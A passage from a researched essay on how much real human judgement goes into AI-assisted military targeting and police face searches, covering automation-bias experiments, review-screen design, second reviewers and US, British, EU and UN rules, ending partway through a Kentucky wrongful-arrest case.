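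The most useful evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a target only if they overheard the person talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

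Both sides may be partly right, since the rules could have required independent verification that some units didn't do. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, thinks that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the military's systems, but that the number of strikes makes the claim of thin review more plausible.

Elliott tried to estimate how thin the review was. The Israeli Air Force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, and he finds it implausible that so few could have reviewed them diligently. But ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had nearly 17 minutes for each, which is tight but 50 times as long as the shortest reported reviews, at 20 seconds. His figures therefore don't confirm those reports, which in any case came from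 intelligence staff, not lawyers.

Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott, objecting that forces don't need a lawyer to review every file and often can't provide one. He also recalled that concerns he raised in such reviews had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians, which is a good argument for providing lawyers when possible. Elliott answered that many of the early targets were probably not urgent. Israel had no troops in Gaza on October 8, so the main threat to its forces was rockets, and he doubted that all the targets were active launch sites.

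If he is right, the shortage of time was partly a choice. Fourteen reviewers working around the clock could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about five weeks. An analyst may not be able to establish in 20 minutes that a target is a fighter, but could check much more than the target's sex.

### Limits set beforehand, or a veto at the end?

Longer reviews would not have changed some of the most important decisions. Before an officer saw any name, other people had chosen the data used to train Lavender to identify militants and the rating at which someone became a target. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers. On the first day of the war, the military leadership also authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, according to Kingsley. Experts told +972 that the carnage in Gaza resulted from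 concerted human decisions.

Some writers conclude that people should exercise judgement mainly before the software runs, by setting its limits and criteria. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues this in a piece for the Modern War Institute, using the example of a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to such a van, and soldiers see one approaching. They may let an attacker through if they hold fire, or kill a family if they shoot. No person or system can eliminate both errors, so someone has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

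Santoro thinks commanders should make that choice in advance, guided by doctrine and law, because a tired soldier with seconds to decide will make it inconsistently. The soldier may have no more information than the system and much less capacity to process it. He thinks operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions under fire.

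He answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for this by saying that a situation too strange for the software to handle will often be too strange for a frightened person as well. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the software should proceed. When both are likely to be wrong and there is time to wait, waiting may be better than trusting either.

Witnesses also told Congress in September 2026 that late approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the British AI security laboratory LASR, warns that human oversight may not scale to faster systems and suggests that these systems escalate decisions only when it truly matters. The software would then have to identify which decisions matter,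 which raises the problem of misplaced confidence again.

Upstream control has its own danger, because a commander who sets a threshold too low repeats the mistake in every case it lets through, not just in one strike, as an officer who wrongly approves it would. Lavender, as +972's sources describe it, is an example of upstream control with bad settings. Deciding early gives people time to test the criteria on known cases, hear objections and make changes, but a commander loses that advantage by hastily lowering the threshold to get more targets.

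#### What only the person at the end can see

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, takes the opposing view in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He argues that close ground combat depends on a kind of judgement that software can't replace. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier infers which it is from context and behaviour, and no commander could have listed all the relevant signs in advance.

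His own story supports his view less clearly than one might expect. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. Although he was on the spot, he had the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that a person should still have made the decision.

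Much of this disagreement depends on what the last person to decide can learn in the time available. Santoro's argument is strongest against an officer who sees only what the software shows, while Ramos's is strongest for a soldier who can see the street. An officer approving names from a list is usually much closer to Santoro's case, so giving that officer a few more seconds to veto won't achieve much. A newer image or a call to someone who can see the building might help more.

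Facts also change after the criteria are set and the target approved. Kingsley describes a November 2023 strike aimed at a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. Seven hours had passed since intelligence officers last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

No threshold set in advance could have shown that the target had gone, but a rule could have required officers to confirm his location within, say, the 30 minutes before the strike. Such a rule uses both kinds of control, because commanders decide beforehand which facts must be true at the moment of the strike and someone checks them just before it. "Is he still there?" is also much easier to answer under pressure than "Do you approve?"

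### When there are only seconds

Missile defence leaves the least time to decide. Suppose that radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at two kilometres a second, and that the interceptor must launch before the missile comes within 60 kilometres. The crew has 20 seconds to decide. In that time a person might notice that a friendly aircraft is due in the area, but couldn't investigate an unfamiliar radar track. If several missiles arrive together, the crew may not even have time to notice that the aircraft is due.

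Commanders therefore have to authorise much of the defence in advance. They can specify the speeds and trajectories at which the system may fire without further approval, the areas it protects, and the periods when automatic fire is on. An incoming ballistic missile moves very differently from an airliner, so a force can automate the response to one and still require a person's approval for the other. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace and on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors.

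The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show why a system that can mistake a friendly jet for a missile needs limits that don't rely only on its own classification, such as air corridors where it may not fire automatically. The crew's most useful power may be to switch off automatic fire. Even if they had no chance to stop one strange engagement, they can switch it off before the next.

This reasoning doesn't extend to most other targets. Defenders have to act before an incoming missile hits, but the attacker usually sets the deadline for a strike on a warehouse, so a force that approves such strikes at the pace of missile defence has chosen that pace.

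### Hold points and caps on volume

A hold point is a place in the process where the software must stop until a person has done something specific. Annett and Giordano, both at the US National Defense University, propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, along with decision logs that others can audit. They argue that friction in military work used to force people to pause, and that AI removes it. They do not report testing the proposal. A useful hold point would probably be narrow, such as no strike on a building without an image from the past month, or none near a school without a second source.

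Software that merges two jobs can remove the pause between them. Elliott cites Israeli academics who say a tool called Fire Factory combines developing a target with analysing how to attack it. He considers keeping these jobs separate an important safeguard, because the staff who choose the weapon shouldn't also decide who should be attacked. Cox replies that intelligence and operations staff work together for good reason, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. A force could keep them in the same room and still require someone to confirm the target before anyone plans the attack.

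A force can roughly estimate the harm that delay does. Suppose a hold point postpones 100 strikes for a day so that analysts can get new photographs. Three of the strikes are wrong, and each would have done 100 units of harm. Analysts catch two of them from the photographs, so the hold prevents 200 units of harm. It is worthwhile if the delay does less than about two units of harm for each of the 97 valid targets. A delay might easily meet that condition for fixed depots, but probably wouldn't for mobile launchers.

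Hold points therefore need an exception for urgent threats, but the exception can become normal practice. RUSI reports that the rules for dynamic strikes, which forces plan and carry out in real time, are often less strict, and that the Israeli military apparently shifted towards such strikes as it ran out of prepared targets. Elliott suspects that it treated 3,600 early targets as dynamic when few were urgent. Commanders could limit overuse by recording the reason for each exception and investigating if exceptions become routine.

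A cap on volume limits how much a force attempts. On October 8, 2023, Israel's high command issued an order limiting the number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day in total. Military officials told the Times that this was a precaution to limit the number of daily strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military dropped the limit two days after the order. Five officers separately told the Times that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, which worked against a cap.

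It might be safer to base a cap on how many targets people can properly check. Ten reviewers on duty at all hours, each taking 20 minutes per recommendation, can check 720 a day. If 1,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 280 a day and reaches nearly 2,000 after a week. Because the backlog never clears, the cap prevents many of the lowest-ranked strikes rather than just delaying them. The force loses little if those targets were minor, but it could lose a lot if the ranking was wrong, and the ranking may come from the same software that recommends the targets.

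A cap or a pause can also fail to make people think. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl expects that time restrictions that make people engage critically with the software may help but probably won't be enough, because the software's assumptions influence how people see the case. An officer who must wait 20 minutes before approving a strike could spend that time looking at the same screen.

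## What should operators see, and do training and second reviewers help?

How well an officer uses extra time depends partly on what the screen shows and when. One of the simplest remedies is to have people record their own judgement before they see the software's output.

### Judging first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 online workers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, using symptoms and a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw its advice along with the puzzle. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Some worked with on-screen timers meant to hurry them.

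| | Followed wrong or inferior advice | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 41% | 76 seconds | 77% |
| No timers, own answer first | 36% | 79 seconds | 79% |
| Timers, advice first | 59% | 41 seconds | 74% |
| Timers, own answer first | 44% | 55 seconds | 76% |

Whether people answered before or after seeing the advice mattered most when they were in a hurry. Answering first made them less likely to follow bad advice, but it took a third longer and didn't reliably improve their accuracy. On a list of 1,000 targets, an extra 14 seconds each would add about four hours of one person's time, though a real target would take longer to judge than a puzzle. A missile-defence crew with 20 seconds in total wouldn't have time to do this.

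In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had 159 people alternate between working with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they tended to keep hurrying without one. If analysts do the same, the rush of a war's first days could affect their reviews for some time afterwards.

Recording a good judgement doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But once the first group had seen the wrong assessment and could revise their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better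 than the 34% in the other group when they responded to the same assessment.

Few people adopted the AI's view. Of the 74 who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's advice and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which suggests that the advice made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, also found that the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong advice.

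It may therefore be better to keep the first judgement on record and treat a disagreement as a reason to get more evidence, instead of just asking the same person to reconsider. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third party settle such disagreements, but they didn't test this.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice can also be a disadvantage when the AI is good. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's advice first improved the doctors' accuracy overall, although wrong advice influenced them more. When doctors judged first, some clung to their own view, while others came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

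If the software proposed every building on a target list, the analyst knows before looking at the first image that the software recommended it. A force could mix in buildings that the software examined but didn't recommend. Adding 200 of these to a list of 1,000 would increase the work by a fifth, and the analyst would still know that the software had recommended five out of six buildings.

### Making people stop and think

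Cognitive forcing functions are techniques that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine, and recording a judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

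One forcing design made people answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
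| Found the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that forced people to think undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice. They made no real difference across all the meals, so they may have led people to reject some good advice. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that when the advice was good, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary design and 67% with a forcing design.

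That five-point loss is a rough inference and could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more as software improves. In 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors, forcing would prevent about four wrong actions and cause about 49 wrong rejections. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong action was at least about 13 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A strike on a fixed building probably meets that condition, but an order for spare parts usually wouldn't.

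People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An agency that chooses a screen by staff preference could therefore pick one that misleads them. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

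It might be better to slow down only the people who rely heavily on the AI. In an exploratory analysis of the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues divided people under time pressure by how much they relied on the AI. On hard puzzles, heavy users scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way. Heavy reliance in the first ten minutes also predicted heavy reliance in the next ten, so software could perhaps identify these people early.

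### When explanations help

People often treat an explanation of an AI's recommendation as another reason to agree, although it is meant to help them find flaws. In much of the research that Romeo and Conti review, explanations increased trust or confidence without helping people notice errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps that highlighted parts of a mammogram, and these improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

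Making explanations longer or shorter doesn't solve the problem. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased people's mental load. Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones misled psychiatrists most when the AI was wrong.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded this from experiments in which 731 people solved mazes. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. In targeting, two dated photographs with a new playground circled would take seconds to check. A paragraph about how the software weighed 40 features of a building would take much longer, and might not help the officer judge whether the recommendation was right. Easier checking may be why more detailed information led Israeli personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully in the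 targeting experiments.

### Making the software's reasoning visible

Chen and colleagues developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model for showing military operators what an automated system is doing. Its three levels cover the system's goals, the reasoning behind its advice, and the outcome it predicts if people follow that advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used the model to design a test with 131 students. In each of 200 simulated missions, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The software was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery.

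With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice 91% of the time instead of 86%, and made correct decisions about a second faster. But the display made almost no difference to how often they rejected wrong advice (73% instead of 72%). Their overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, almost entirely because they agreed with the software more often when it was right.

The fuller display revealed the mistakes. If the software had overlooked the effect of rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's graph. The students had to notice that the symbol was missing, which is harder than noticing a warning. Listing any factor that appears on the map but not in the calculation might help.

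#### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical option is to leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each possibility. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. The person proposes a hypothesis, such as "this building is a barracks", and the software helps test it. The display that the US Navy tested after the Vincennes disaster similarly set out the evidence for and against an officer's current assessment.

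The closest experimental evidence comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, in which Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied how much information people saw in another simulated vehicle task and whether they received a recommendation. People with a recommendation decided faster and more accurately. Those without one seemed to study the extra information more closely, but it didn't improve their decisions.

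This counts against removing recommendations from routine, well-defined choices, but it doesn't directly test Miller's idea. For such choices, the software can calculate a right answer from information that everyone has. An analyst deciding what a building is used for may gain more from seeing the opposing evidence, since the software's information may be out of date.

### Confidence, sources and dates

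Telling people how confident the software is may help direct their attention. Tatasciore and colleagues showed about half of their students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students knew that these meant 90% and 60%.

| Label | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
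| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |

The last two columns follow from the published rates. Checking improved accuracy a great deal when the software was unsure and reduced it slightly when the software was confident. But students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. Perhaps they were already checking the doubtful cases, or perhaps they did better on those cases but worse on the others.

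Pilots responded similarly in a study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise. Seeing continually updated confidence ratings for the system's recommendations made the pilots less prone to automation bias in decisions about ice on the aircraft, but many rejected every low-confidence recommendation, including correct ones.

These labels were useful because they were accurate. When software gives a wrong answer with high confidence because of an old record, that record's date and source would be more useful.

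The evidence for displaying dates and sources comes more from accidents than from experiments, and those accidents also show that people can ignore warnings. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old data before the Minab strike. Kahn and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who ignored several alerts telling him to keep his hands on the wheel before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot. An officer shouldn't be able to dismiss a date with one click if it is important enough to stop a strike.

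### A screen for a proposed strike

A screen for a strike on a fixed building could put these ideas together by revealing information in the following order:

| Step | What the analyst sees or does | Error it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latest image beside an older one, both dated, without the software's label or score | Seeing only what the label suggests |
| 2 | A choice of "military", "civilian" or "can't tell", with space for a reason | Approving without forming a judgement |
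| 3 | Other evidence, grouped by its original source and dated | Counting several copies of one old record as separate evidence |
| 4 | The software's identification, with the best evidence for and against it | Sticking to a first impression |
| 5 | A list of missing or contradictory information | Overlooking something that isn't there |
| 6 | How often similar identifications proved right in recent checks | Mistaking a score for the chance of being right |
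| 7 | Nearby civilian sites and expected harm, using sources outside the target database | Repeating an error in the database |
| 8 | "Reject", "get more evidence" or "send for approval"; the last is unavailable without an image from the past month | Dismissing a warning about old data |

Suppose the target record calls a building a barracks. In step 1 the analyst notices a painted yard and a separate entrance, so chooses "can't tell". The software then identifies the building as a barracks and shows three reports that agree. But the analyst already knows from step 3 that all three reports copied the same 11-year-old record, so they count as only one piece of evidence. The analyst asks for a check against public maps and recent observations.

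If each review took four minutes, 1,000 targets would need 67 person-hours, or about three people on duty at all hours. Requests for further evidence would add more. The experiments give some support to the first two steps, while the rules on dates and sources are based mainly on known accidents. The combination is untested, and eight steps may be too many. Analysts who use the screen every day might learn to click "can't tell" and type "unclear" just to reach the software's answer.

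A face-search screen could follow the same order. The examiner would compare the images before seeing a score or rank, and the detective would then have to enter a fact that didn't come from the face, such as the suspect's height or location that day.

### Does training work?

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective. But the study only compared cadets with civilians, so it can't show how well a training course would work.

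Older experiments tested training. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about the bias before a simulated flight task. The training reduced errors of commission, but not errors of omission. It seems easier to teach people to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. A follow-up with professional aircrews, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), found that neither the training nor prompts to verify the automation had an effect.

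A more recent doctoral experiment tested three aids that people use while making a decision, comparing them with a control group. The 156 participants worked on military cyber-intelligence problems. The aids were a challenge to the participant's conclusion, a prompt for alternative scenarios, and help with reasoning about probabilities. Challenging the conclusion worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

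That effect, 1.3 standard deviations, is very large, and the finding needs repeating before a force relies on it. But it fits with earlier medical research, which Buçinca and colleagues cite as evidence that interrupting doctors during a diagnosis works better than teaching them about bias beforehand. Asking "what would make this wrong?" might therefore do more good as a required part of each review than as part of an annual course.

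Training in the subject itself may also help. Romeo and Conti report a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with an AI system. Those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with its mistakes. They may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, but it makes sense that someone who knows what a healing wound looks like can recognise a bad recommendation. By the same reasoning, an analyst may gain more from a week studying school buildings in satellite images than from a lecture on automation bias.

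The order of examples in a course could also matter. In an experiment with 116 people, Nourani and colleagues found that those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A sensible course would show both successes and failures, perhaps with some failures early on, and tell trainees how common each is.

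Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of policy as the technology changes. A Tesla recall shows why an update may call for new training. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and changed their software to add controls and alerts, but drivers didn't have to take a course or a test, and could ignore the written summary. A military user whose language model changes overnight could likewise go without training on the new version unless the force requires a new qualification.

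### Adding a second reviewer

Direct evidence suggests that adding a second person does not reliably prevent errors, though some laws require one for certain face matches. In the 2000 experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. The professional crews in the follow-up still made these errors.

One possible reason is that each person relies on the other. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 50% of errors. If two reviewers each relax and catch only 30%, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 51%. The force has doubled the number of reviewers for almost no benefit, although the record shows two signatures. The aircrew results don't prove this happened, since both people could also have missed the same thing for the same reason.

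A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is also less independent. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label that supposedly came from another person changed volunteers' ratings as much as one from a computer. Romeo and Conti summarise a study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that doctors tended to follow diagnostic advice whether it came from a person or AI. These studies give good reason to hide the first answer from the second reviewer, though they didn't compare blind and informed second reviews.

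Blind review also produces useful disagreements. Take 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors, and two reviewers who each catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results would be as follows:

| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 5 | 884 |
| They disagree | 10 | 93 |
| Both reject | 5 | 2 |

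A third person could then concentrate on the 103 disagreements, using evidence that the first two didn't have. Five errors would still get through, and probably more if the first two reviewers shared an outdated database.

A second review can also discourage disagreement if only disagreements trigger it. Catalonia's RisCanvi system estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its rating needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may not be why that rate is low, but it makes agreeing easier than objecting. A force that wants honest objections could also require a second review for a random sample of cases where officials agree with the system.

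### Results from professionals and from others

Many of the most encouraging results come from students or online workers. Tests on professionals are fewer, and their results are more mixed.

| Remedy | Professionals | Students, online workers and other lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Doctors resisted wrong advice better, but AI-first review was more accurate | Better first judgements; mixed effects on final ones |
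| Waiting for advice or having to request it | Little direct evidence | Less reliance on wrong advice |
| Explanations | Heatmaps helped radiologists only when the AI was right | More acceptance of good advice; little help with bad advice |
| Confidence displays | Less automation bias among pilots, but too many rejections at low confidence | No overall benefit |
| Training about automation bias | No effect on aircrews | Fewer errors of commission, but not of omission |
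| A second person | Errors persisted in aircrews | No fewer errors |

Professionals may gain more than lay people from making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, because their unaided judgement is better. A clumsy design would also hinder them more, since an experienced analyst can often dismiss a bad target at a glance and would resent having to complete eight steps to do it. The system could save analysts time by letting them reject a target at any point, while still requiring every step before approval.

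## What do law and policy require of the human role?

Most rules on military and police AI require that a person be able to refuse a machine's recommendation, but few specify what the person must check first. Older laws were written without AI in mind, but they are clearer than most new policies in ruling out a reviewer who approves everything within seconds and never opens the evidence.

### The duty to verify a target

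Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats these duties as customary law, which binds states that haven't joined.

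How much verification is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions, so the duty to verify targets requires much more before a strike on a fixed building than in missile defence. According to Just Security, the strike on the school is hard to reconcile with this duty, because unclassified satellite images showed that the building was no longer military. Failing to verify a target is a separate violation from hitting a civilian building.

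The law doesn't specify a minimum review time or number of sources. It is also unclear how far a force can use a shortage of reviewers as an excuse when it chose to plan a thousand strikes at once. If that excuse always worked, a force could weaken the duty by lengthening its target list.

The United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. An officer could argue that the software's high confidence score made the belief reasonable. That argument would be fair if the force had tested the software on similar buildings and checked that its data was recent, but weak if nobody knew how old the data was.

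US targeting doctrine is more specific than the treaty. It requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label from a database. Military lawyers review targets too, but a lawyer who sees only an outdated label can't tell that it is wrong.

### What the Pentagon means by "appropriate"

The best-known American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

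The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. The right level does change, but the Pentagon could still set minimum checks for common situations, such as a strike on a fixed building.

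Decision support mostly falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that aren't weapons. The directive therefore probably doesn't cover software that only ranks buildings for an analyst, even if a missile later hits one of them. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply to such software, but their standard, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", is no more precise than the directive's.

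Human approval also affects how the directive classifies a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it doesn't need the senior review that many autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. An operator who accepts the software's suggestion presumably counts as having selected the target. The classification doesn't depend on how long the operator spent on the evidence.

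It can also be unclear how much a single approval covers. In an example from the same Just Security article, a brigade sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. A person approved the original attack, but may not have considered whether the drones could tell those tanks from other vehicles nearby.

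#### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No update appears to have followed by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it as needed. Someone could meet that definition by correcting the software after a bad strike.

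The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI use complies with privacy and civil liberties law. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, says more broadly that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

Congress may go further. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. If its provisions become law, systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses.

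The rules on the human role in nuclear decisions are changing too. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that a 2024 White House framework told agencies not to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The June memorandum rescinded the 2024 policy and its associated guidance, presumably including that framework. The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. It therefore seems narrower than the 2024 framework, which also protected the human role in preparing the information a president receives.

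### International commitments and British policy

The United States launched the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it isn't legally binding.

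The UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they affect decision support only indirectly. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. A 2025 draft included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings, says some participants at a consultation in early 2026 complained that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text.

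The expert group agreed on its report on September 4, 2026. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that the report required control and human judgement and described how people should exercise them. Austria welcomed the common ground but objected that a few delegations had forced through late changes, including deleting important paragraphs. The 2025 draft is therefore not a reliable guide to what states finally accepted. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own methods.

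On November 21, the convention's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks have so far produced no new legal duty for operators.

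Britain's defence policy on AI is broader than the American directive. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including decision support. It sets out how staff should apply the ministry's ethical principles, which require clear human responsibility for a system's outcomes and a defined means of human control throughout its life. The main parts of the ministry must also appoint senior officers responsible for AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three such policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

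### Rules for police

#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but applies to police. Its rules for high-risk systems cover face searches and several other police uses, such as assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A separate article requires the police force using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness of the bias is a modest requirement, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation knew their aid could fail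 and still followed it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. These authorities are among the main users of such systems, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's effect.

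The Act's introductory text also suggests that having the system log the two verifications automatically could be enough. A log might not show whether the second person saw the first person's answer. In the experiments on crews, adding a second person didn't reliably prevent errors.

Another provision may protect suspects better. When police use an identification system to search recorded footage, they may not rely solely on its output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. An arrest therefore needs other grounds, and having more people check the same match does not provide them. A similar ban covers live identification, which police may use in public only for a few serious purposes and normally with prior authorisation.

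The restrictions on live identification have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for these police uses.

#### A ruling in Kentucky

A US court has applied the constitution's general limits on arrest to a face match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition.

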